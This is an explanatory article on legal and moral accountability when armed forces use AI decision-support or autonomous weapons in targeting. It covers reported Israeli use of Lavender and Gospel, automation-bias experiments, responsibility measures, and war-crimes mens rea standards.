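# Accountability for AI-assisted and autonomous targeting when human judgment is thin or absent

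## What counts as human judgment in a strike, and what does accountability require?

Accountability for AI-assisted and autonomous targeting concerns who must answer, and to whom, when armed forces use software to help choose targets and an attack breaks the law. An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action, but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) lists reported uses of decision-support systems by Israel in Gaza, by both sides in the war in Ukraine and by the United States against the Houthis in Yemen. International humanitarian law, the treaties and custom on the conduct of war, governs all such attacks. Its main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977).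 A person or body is accountable when it must explain an act and bear consequences for it, whether punishment, reparation or discipline.

### One strike and the people behind it

Suppose an army uses a program that compares phone records, drone footage and an intelligence database to produce a ranked list of buildings. One entry near the top is a four-storey block of flats, which the program labels the command post of an armed group, with a confidence score of 91 per cent. The officer on duty sees the address, the score and a photograph, and has sixty more entries to review. He approves the entry after twenty seconds. Half an hour later, a bomb hits the block and kills fourteen civilians. The armed group had moved out eight months earlier, but the database still held the old entry. Nobody had opened that morning's drone footage, which showed children playing in the courtyard.

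Many people in this story helped to kill civilians, though none of them wanted to. The unit that owns the database had stopped checking old addresses. The developers trained the program to find known command posts and never measured how it handled stale records. The vendor advertised the program's speed. An analyst passed the list on unchanged. A legal adviser had cleared "command posts" as a category weeks earlier and never saw this target. The duty officer was the approver, whose authorization the army requires before it strikes a proposed target. The commander had set a daily number of targets and a tolerable number of civilian deaths for each. The state had bought the system and written the procedures.

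Each person involved can point to somebody else with some justification. Researchers call this the "many hands" problem. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute link it to the opacity of the software, since nobody may be able to reconstruct why the program produced a particular output. Both concerns arose in the debate on autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun expect similar problems with decision-support systems, and expect them to start earlier, because staff use these systems long before anyone fires.

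Civilian deaths do not by themselves make a strike unlawful. Three rules decide that.

- Distinction: attackers may strike only military targets, never civilians or civilian buildings.
- Proportionality: they may not attack when the civilian harm they should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to limit harm.

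These rules apply to what people knew or could have found out beforehand, so an honest mistake can be lawful. The imaginary strike is hard to defend because no one opened the footage.

### How a target moves through the system

A strike is part of a procedure that soldiers call the joint targeting cycle. Dorsey divides it into six phases, which in practice overlap and loop back. Commanders first define the goals of the campaign. Staff then develop targets by identifying, verifying and prioritizing them. Next they compare the available means of attack and judge how well each would work. They then assign particular forces, such as an aircraft or an artillery battery. A crew carries out the mission, still bound by the law and the rules of engagement. Finally, staff assess the result and adjust the next round.

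Decision-support systems are used mostly in target development, the comparison of means and execution. In the imaginary strike, the fatal error occurred during target development. By the time the officer looked at his screen, the program had already determined which buildings he would consider. This is why Dorsey objects to treating such systems as mere tools. People who think of them that way tend to regard their errors as harmless because they assume a human will catch them later. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use a case study of the Israeli army's reported practice since October 2023 to argue that these systems now play a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may exclude people from legally significant decisions.

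An autonomous weapon system occupies a much smaller part of the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun place it only in mission execution, where it identifies, selects and engages targets in one continuous sequence. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

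The timing of human judgment also changes, because whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess the legality of the attack in advance. Often they assess it for a type of target within some area and period, rather than for a particular vehicle or person. So even here, somebody has usually weighed the attack, though earlier and in general terms. That assessment may no longer hold an hour later if, for example, a school bus has turned into the road.

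### When approval becomes routine

The line between the two kinds of system is much less clear in an operations room than in the definitions. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence battery, which can be either kind depending on its mode. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the battery engages on its own.

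The same change can happen without any setting. When outputs come fast and operators trust the machine over their own critical judgment, a tendency known as automation bias, they may approve whatever appears. Blanchard and Bruun call a decision-support system in that condition a "de facto" autonomous weapon. They mention Israel's Gospel system, in which a person reportedly still gives the formal authorization while the process as a whole pushes recommendations quickly towards attack.

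Diplomats have drawn a different line. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent years negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target parameters beforehand. When the group closed its work on 4 September 2026, the chair explained that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for, according to an automatic UN transcript.

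Under this description, a Patriot battery would seem to have the relevant capability even on days when its crew keeps it in manual mode. The program that proposed the block of flats falls outside the description because it cannot fire anything. That is true no matter how mechanically the officer approves its list, so only the ordinary rules of humanitarian law apply to him.

### Authorization and deliberation

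In those twenty seconds, the officer formally authorized the strike without deliberating, though authorization and deliberation usually go together. Formal authorization is approval by someone with the authority to give it, whether or not that person examined the case. Deliberation means weighing both the evidence that a target is lawful and the expected harm to civilians.

The speed of an approval is only a rough sign of how much judgment went into it. An officer who has watched a building for three weeks can approve an attack on it in five seconds and have deliberated fully. Another who studies a score for ten minutes without access to the evidence behind it contributes little judgment. Meaningful judgment requires information, time, competence and the power to refuse the strike. The imaginary officer probably had the competence, but he had almost no time, and his only information was a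 number and a photograph. He could formally refuse, but a commander who expects a daily total makes that difficult.

The officer could fairly object that commanders have always relied on work they did not do themselves, and that no general re-interviews every informant before approving a raid. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that humanitarian law lets people rely on automated technology for parts of these assessments, but only within a limit, since people must remain able to foresee and control, within reason, what a weapon does. States still argue about where that limit lies. If the analyst had spent two days on the block of flats, the officer's glance would matter much less. In the hypothetical, however, everyone in the chain assumed somebody else had done the weighing, and the approval form would look the same in either case.

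### "Meaningful human control"

The best-known name for what was missing is "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, who headed the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013, but the idea of human control over weapons was older. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces it to a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin and to the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons.

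The new word was "meaningful", and Article 36 (2016) defended it from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatever. The other is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise fits the duty officer closely, although Article 36 was writing about autonomous weapons. The group conceded that "meaningful" only marks a threshold for others to define, and it proposed four elements to start from:

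- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene;
- a framework of accountability that takes in the people who make and maintain the system as well as the commander.

People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about what humans should control. For Article 36, it is the individual attack, because that is the unit humanitarian law uses for its judgments. The group feared that as machines operate over wider areas for longer, armed forces will start to call a whole operation one "attack" and assess it only once. Human Rights Watch (2016) referred to control over the selection and engagement of targets. UNIDIR noted that others mean control over the weapon system.

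They also disagree about how people exercise it. Some want an operator to make every critical decision, including whether to attack a given target. Others think designers can supply enough control by building a reliable and predictable system. One of the concept's original authors, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, holds that the relevant control is a set of processes and rules and has little to do with physical control of the weapon. If the operator must make every critical decision, the officer in the imaginary strike plainly failed. His twenty seconds might have been tolerable under the designers' approach if the army had tested the program thoroughly and kept the database current, and the failure then lies mostly with other people.

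Governments have not settled on the wording. The 2025 draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and attached measures such as limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. By September 2026 the wording was "control and human judgment". Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

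The November 2026 conference did not settle the matter. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States and Russia were among the powers that blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and still asks for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

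### What accountability is for, and before whom

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the negotiators in March that meaningful accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control. If that is right, nobody can properly be held accountable for the strike on the block of flats. But whether it is right depends on what accountability is meant to achieve, and it has at least four possible aims.

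Of the purposes of accountability, punishment most needs a guilty individual. Reparation means compensating the survivors, rebuilding the flats and perhaps apologizing, which a state or a company can do even if nobody had a guilty mind. A third purpose is finding the truth. The families want to know why the bomb fell on them, and the answer is in logs, database entries and the footage nobody opened. The fourth is deterrence, which works only if the consequences fall on someone able to change what happens next. Jailing the duty officer while the daily number stays in place would probably teach other duty officers to look at the screen for a minute instead of twenty seconds.

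A response to a strike can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A government may quickly pay the families without admitting anything or explaining what happened. A thorough military inquiry may establish the facts but lead to no charges.

No single forum handles all four. A person can be tried in a court-martial, an ordinary national court or the International Criminal Court. Prosecutors must prove mens rea, the state of mind (such as intent or knowledge) that the crime requires. Armed forces can also discipline their own members, often out of public view. A state answers to other states through diplomatic claims or sometimes at the International Court of Justice, where private victims cannot sue. A company answers in a domestic court, usually in a suit for damages. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over companies.

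The December 2025 draft addresses only part of this. Under it, states must ensure individual accountability and effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But the draft does not specify which of the database owner, the vendor, the officer and the commander is responsible, and it contains nothing on reparation for victims.

Whether anyone can still answer for such a strike can therefore mean two things. The first is whether existing law can hold someone responsible, which depends on the definitions of crimes, the rules on what counts as an act of the state, and the evidence. The second is whether that person would deserve to be held responsible. Legislators could settle the first question by making every approver liable for every mistaken strike. There would then always be a defendant, but often he would be a scapegoat, such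 as a tired officer with sixty entries to clear. The commander who set the daily number might deserve much of the blame without having committed any existing offence.

Philosophers who warn of a responsibility gap argue that a machine can cause a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Their claim is about desert, or what people deserve, so a conviction would not refute it. Desert matters most for punishment. If an officer approved a strike in twenty seconds, the state can pay for the flats that were hit and publish the log of the approval before anyone has decided how much the officer was to blame.

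## How much do people examine the targets that software proposes?

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected fighters. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), one of his sources reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, roughly as long as the imaginary officer spent on the block of flats. Critics of AI targeting often repeat the figure, so its origin and reliability matter.

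### Lavender and Gospel

Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI-generated targets, according to the text that Progressive Hub reposted. As Fortune (2024) summarized their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant the person matched. High scorers became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The underlying data also included some civil defence workers. Israeli intelligence knew that the program identified militants correctly only about 90 per cent of the time.

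The officers described a very light review. Early in the war the army gave them "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had picked someone. Staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and mainly checked that the target was male. B., an officer quoted by Common Dreams, said the check took "just a few seconds" and recalled that officers did run checks at first.

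If one in ten of the roughly 37,000 names was wrong, the program had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and a check on the target's sex could catch only the women among them. At twenty seconds a name, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same time. A longer look at the names was therefore feasible, although a man's location and the people around him change by the hour and need a fresh check before any strike.

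Another program, called Habsora in Hebrew and Gospel in English, proposes buildings as targets. The Conversation recounts an earlier +972 report that the program generates targets "almost automatically"; a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks people on Lavender's list and alerts the army when they come home, often to their families. A quick check helps least when the target is at home, because proportionality depends on who else is in the house, and confirming that the target is a man doesn't show who is with him.

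The head of a clandestine Israeli intelligence unit had set out the thinking behind such systems in *The Human–Machine Team*, a book about AI-powered warfare that he wrote under a pseudonym. The +972 article quotes him on the "human bottleneck" that slows both finding and approving targets, a view that gives people who hold it a reason to keep approval short.

The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. It says the software's output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* reports that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The dispute is therefore about how the army used the software, and the claims about the scores, the 37,000 names, the error rate and the seconds spent on each name all come from anonymous sources. Fortune could not verify them. The accounts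 of six insiders are still some evidence, and the army's reply is compatible with them, since an officer who approves a name in twenty seconds has formally made the decision.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, object more specifically that reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* article, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted in the rules of engagement. Their two-sentence footnote is too brief to settle the matter. But if they are right, the most important judgment was the decision about which score was high enough, made before any name reached an approver. Both accounts may be partly true. With a low threshold, more wrong names reach the approvers, and hurried approvers catch fewer of them.

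### Speed, and the hearing of September 2026

The American evidence is about speed. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting program called the Maven Smart System, needed twenty people to match a cell that had more than two thousand support staff during Operation Iraqi Freedom. In the 2026 war against Iran, senior commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

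Neither fact shows what approvers do with the time. A staff could use a faster search to give each target a longer look. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will take over technical and tactical details so that people can turn to larger questions, such as compliance with humanitarian law. But compliance often depends on those details, as in the imaginary strike, where it depended on one old database entry and one morning's drone footage.

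On 16 September 2026, months after the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony was a warning and included no measurements of how approvers behave. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what legislators should ask the Defense Department about AI in targeting and its protections against civilian harm. It would be especially useful to know how long approvers spend on each proposal and how many proposals they reject, figures that an army already has if it logs its approvals.

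### Experiments on deference

Without such figures, researchers have turned to experiments. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random and was described as coming from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched in response to an algorithm's advice in an estimated 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent of cases for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Trust in the algorithm seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with more. But these rates include sensible switches to correct advice, so they do not directly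 measure error.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. In each trial, participants saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies and shown for 650 milliseconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Because the robot's advice was worthless, deference to it was easier to see.

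When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, worse than chance, in the second. The robot had warned the first group that it could be wrong.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants were relying on their memory of a glimpse, their average confidence was about 55 out of 100, and they had no way to tell that the advice was random. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Their result applies best to an approver who, like the duty officer, has nothing to check the program's output against.

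In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. Cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates, adjusted for skill and background, are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

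The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer was right and there was no reason to switch. It covers 516 trials by cadets, which is nearly all of the roughly 519 expected if 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and an algorithm advised in 44 per cent of them. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

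Other work gives some evidence against automation bias. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a researcher describes an experiment run with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The researcher also complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found that no participant mentioned following the robot blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But few people would describe their own conduct as blind, and written comments are weaker evidence than recorded choices.

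Real operators have erred both by relying too much on automation and by rejecting correct information. Horowitz and Kahn write that in 2003, Patriot units routinely defaulted to automated settings, and failures in the batteries' automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

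None of these experiments included orders. Participants could refuse the advice without penalty, whereas Lavender's users, according to the officers, had an army policy that allowed them to adopt its lists. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could also lead to bad results, and that the cause would then be a decision higher up. A well-trained officer may approve a wrong name in seconds because his superiors defined the job that way.

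### Measuring the human share

A log that records only approvals cannot show whether the approvers made any difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure this, with a weapon that classifies targets and leaves the last word to a person as their example. Their formula for this case is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

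Y is the machine's classification, "target" or "not a target", and Z is the outcome, a strike or no strike. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that always turns out the same way has none. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the classification is known. In the model, only the person can produce this remaining uncertainty, so dividing it by the total uncertainty about the outcome gives the human share, from 0 to 1.

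Suppose that half of all candidates end in a strike, and that the approver overturns 2 per cent of the machine's outputs, proposed strikes and proposed rejections equally often. Half struck means that H(Z) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Z|Y) = −0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98) ≈ 0.113 + 0.029 ≈ 0.14 bits

The human share is therefore about 0.14. This is much larger than 2 per cent because rare departures from the machine's advice are hard to predict, so they carry a lot of information. An approver who accepts everything has a share of zero.

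The duty officer's share would be smaller even at the same rate of refusal, because he sees only the buildings the program nominates and the rest stay excluded. If it nominates half of all candidates and he refuses 2 per cent of those, his share drops to about 0.07.

The formula measures an officer's influence on decisions, which can differ from how carefully the officer deliberates. An officer who rolled dice to choose which 2 per cent to overturn would also score 0.14, and one who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for every building would score 1, the maximum. Conversely, an officer who studied each file for an hour and agreed every time would score zero. The measure also gives equal weight to wrongly striking a block of flats and wrongly sparing an ammunition store. It describes an average over many decisions, whereas an inquiry usually concerns one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective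 Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later added two measures for a single past interaction.

The model is more useful for predicting when a human approver will matter. Douer and Meyer rate the person and the machine by sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell targets from non-targets. If the person weighs errors as the machine's designers did and the machine is more than twice as sensitive, a rational person relies on it so heavily that the human share falls below 20 per cent. At three times the sensitivity, the share is close to zero. It rises again to between 40 and 50 per cent if the person weighs errors very differently from the designers, for instance by fearing a wrongful strike far more than they did. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute much only when they have independent information or better judgment. They warn that keeping a person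 in the loop without either can leave that person with the blame for what the system did. The calculations assume stable conditions and an approver who knows exactly how good the machine is, and they ignore time pressure.

A larger human share in a decision does not necessarily make it better. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort items as intact or defective with the help of a classifier. Students with poor discrimination and an accurate classifier should have taken a 12 per cent share in the decisions, but they took 46 per cent. They gave too much weight to their own evidence and performed worse than the classifier would have done alone. Someone approving targets in that position would reject sound targets and approve unsound ones, yet would look more involved than a colleague who accepted the whole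 list.

### What makes a review real

The experiments give little reason to expect much from extra time alone, which reformers often ask for. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to study the returned image, and most still switched to the robot's answer when it differed from theirs. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched only about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with more hidden detail.

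There is better evidence for giving people independent sources. The cadets had a guide to check against and rarely followed wrong advice, and the responsibility model gives a reason to expect this. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the most effective designs prompted users to verify the output themselves, while simplistic or overly demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. In the duty officer's case, a useful screen would open that morning's drone footage and show the date of the database entry. The officer would need footage that the program had not already interpreted, since otherwise the check would not be independent.

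Blind checks, in which the approver judges the evidence before seeing the machine's conclusion, are promising but less well tested. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its view, and most abandoned it anyway. People seem to keep a first judgment only when they can go back to the evidence behind it.

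Knowing the program's test record also affects how trained people use it. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when they learned that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Civilians of the same age switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people wrongly defer more often to a consistently accurate aid than to one whose accuracy varies. Approvers who are used to a program being right are therefore poorly prepared to notice when it is wrong.

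An army can test how carefully approvers examine targets by slipping entries it knows to be false into their queue, with a safeguard that prevents strikes on those entries, and counting how many they reject. The test would reveal an officer who was approving 98% of targets at random, because he would also approve about 98 of every hundred false ones.

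## Can the person who approves a strike be convicted of a war crime?

An officer who approves almost every target on his list may be doing his job badly, but to convict him of a war crime, prosecutors must also prove a guilty state of mind (mens rea). Most people who approve a wrong target believe it is the right one. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the resulting gap, in which an algorithm carries out the conduct, or a human does so relying on an algorithm, and no human has the mens rea that the crime requires.

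The person who approves a strike can be convicted of a war crime in some cases. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, gives the clear example of an operator who notices that the machine has picked out a protected person and lets the attack go ahead anyway. Cases between that operator and one who suspects nothing are harder, and courts have not yet had to decide them. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. Lawyers therefore argue from older trials about shelling, sniping and militia massacres.

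### Attacking civilians

Two war crimes in the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), come closest to the strike on the block of flats. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, with a parallel crime for civilian buildings. The other is launching a disproportionate attack. Judges read the treaty together with the Elements of Crimes, a document that splits each offence into the parts prosecutors must prove. For an attack on civilians these are, besides a link to an armed conflict:

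1. the perpetrator directed an attack;
2. its object was the civilian population as such, or individual civilians taking no direct part in hostilities;
3. the perpetrator intended those civilians to be its object.

It is unclear whether an officer at a desk "directs" an attack that a pilot carries out. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that "directing" seems to cover every step in deciding on an attack, whereas "launching" and "making" seem limited to the use of violence. On that reading, the duty officer's approval counts as directing. The Rome Statute punishes this conduct even if nobody is killed or injured, while the matching crime in Additional Protocol I also requires death or serious injury, which prosecutors must trace to the attack.

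The words "as such" separate civilians who are the target from civilians who die because they were near a military target. A family killed beside a real command post raises a question of proportionality. In the imaginary strike there was no command post, and the bomb hit exactly the building the officer had approved. The object of the attack was therefore civilian, but prosecutors could not show that he intended this, because he thought he was striking an armed group.

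Article 30 of the Statute sets the mental element for any crime that has no special rule. A person intends conduct if he means to engage in it, and intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. The civilian status of the people in a building is a circumstance, so prosecutors must show that the officer knew they were civilians.

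Suspicion does not meet that standard. In the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges held in 2009 that a defendant must be almost certain that a consequence will follow. They ruled out *dolus eventualis*, a standard from some civil-law countries under which it is enough to foresee a possible result and go ahead anyway. Coco concludes that an operator who fails to spot the machine's error will usually not know that the victims are civilians, and therefore will not intend to target civilians. On that reasoning, the duty officer would be acquitted because he trusted the program.

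### Disproportionate attack

If the program were instead right about the command post, but families lived on the floors above it, the officer might have to answer for a disproportionate attack. Prosecutors would have to prove that he launched an attack knowing it would cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated. If Gaeta's narrower reading of "launched" is right, the word is hard to apply to someone who only approved the strike.

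The knowledge requirement is a bigger obstacle. As Coco reads a footnote in the Elements of Crimes, the perpetrator must himself have judged the harm excessive. On this reading, an officer who weighed fourteen lives against one command post, judged the harm excessive and signed anyway is guilty, but an officer who never weighed them is not. Coco thinks automation bias could exclude liability for this crime even more often than for attacks on civilians.

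Gaeta points out that it is also missing from the Statute's list for non-international armed conflicts. If judges classify a war between a state and an armed group that way, prosecutors can charge only the crime of attacking civilians.

### Recklessness in The Hague

The UN's International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a less demanding standard. It tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The crime in his case came from Additional Protocol I, which requires the perpetrator to have acted "wilfully". In 2003 the trial judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol, as Coco quotes it, describes a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary negligence,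 where the person never thought about the danger, does not count.

Gaeta explains the judgment by separating the act from its circumstances. The Galić judges seem to have required intention only for the act of attacking, and a lower level of fault for the fact that the people attacked were civilians. They wrote that it is enough if the perpetrator "should have been aware" of that fact. Those words usually describe negligence, so there is some doubt about how low the Galić standard is.

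Other authorities also support a recklessness standard. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites the same tribunal's Delalić judgment of 1998, which allowed judges to infer intention from excessive risk-taking. Kumar also cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who wrote in 1999 that a court may convict someone who shells a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. The American military, by contrast, generally reads "willfully" to mean deliberately, so recklessness alone would not be enough.

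The choice of standard matters for some approvers and makes no difference to others:

| What the approver had in mind | Rome Statute, on the narrow reading | Galić |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the building is full of civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| Sees a real risk of it and approves anyway | Not guilty | Guilty, if the risk was unjustified |
| Never thinks of the risk | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, though "should have been aware" leaves room |

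Suppose a colleague told the duty officer on Monday that two old addresses on the list were ordinary homes. On Tuesday he approves the strike on the block of flats without checking the date of its entry. The Galić judges could convict him, but he would be acquitted on the narrow reading of the Rome Statute because he knew only that the entry might be out of date.

Few people who approve strikes want to kill civilians, so almost any realistic case against one will be about the risk they accepted. Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) focuses on this problem in semi-autonomous weapons and AI support for targeting decisions. Bo argues that intent should include *dolus eventualis* and recklessness, because this would better capture what is criminal about knowingly accepting that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians.

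How far intent extends also affects whether the ICC can punish indiscriminate attacks. An attack that is not aimed at any particular military target is indiscriminate, and humanitarian law forbids it, but the Rome Statute contains no general crime of indiscriminate attack. Gaeta quotes Bo's description of an "either/or situation". If intent covers at least the most serious risk-taking, the ICC can punish most indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians; otherwise, it cannot punish most of them.

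The Yugoslavia tribunal read the crime of attacking civilians broadly, and the ICC has partly done the same. In 2019, in the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, ICC judges treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Coco cautions that the defendant must still at least have been aware that civilians were in the area. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2022) finds this approach strained, because an indiscriminate attack involves a "lack of targeting" while the crime judges rely on consists of targeting civilians. Gaeta doubts that the ICC has any legal basis for the approach.

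Bo concedes that most approvers would still escape conviction under the proposal. According to the Asser Institute (2021), the Hague research centre where Bo works, Bo finds that even *dolus eventualis* may be impossible to establish in most cases where people and machines work together, because the machine changes the conditions under which people perceive and think. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Nothing on the duty officer's screen suggested children in a courtyard, so he belongs in the bottom row of the table, where a lower standard barely helps the prosecution. The proposal works best against the better-informed colleague who had heard about Monday's mistakes.

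### Honest mistakes and deliberate ignorance

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. That condition is easy to meet for attacks on civilians, because the mental element includes awareness that the target is civilian. A person who sincerely believes he is bombing a command post lacks that awareness.

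Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact does not have to be reasonable to defeat the charge. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, suggest instead that the real issue is whether an operator who relied on faulty AI-generated intelligence made a "reasonable mistake of fact". A foolish belief is as much a defence as a sensible one, although judges may find it harder to accept that anyone held it. If recklessness is enough to convict, reasonableness matters again, because a person who realized he might be mistaken can no longer rely on the mistake.

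The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo was replying in 2025, does not think this is unique to AI. A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" is not a war criminal either. Heller argues that the gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers, and he expects more accurate machines to make it smaller.

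Bo answers that nobody can make the comparison, because armed forces do not publish reliable figures on human targeting errors. Bo adds that a program's accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to a real war, and that the word "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole system, to which many people contributed. This is a strong reply about armies, but it is less useful to a prosecutor, who still has to show what one approver knew. On that narrower point, Heller seems to be right.

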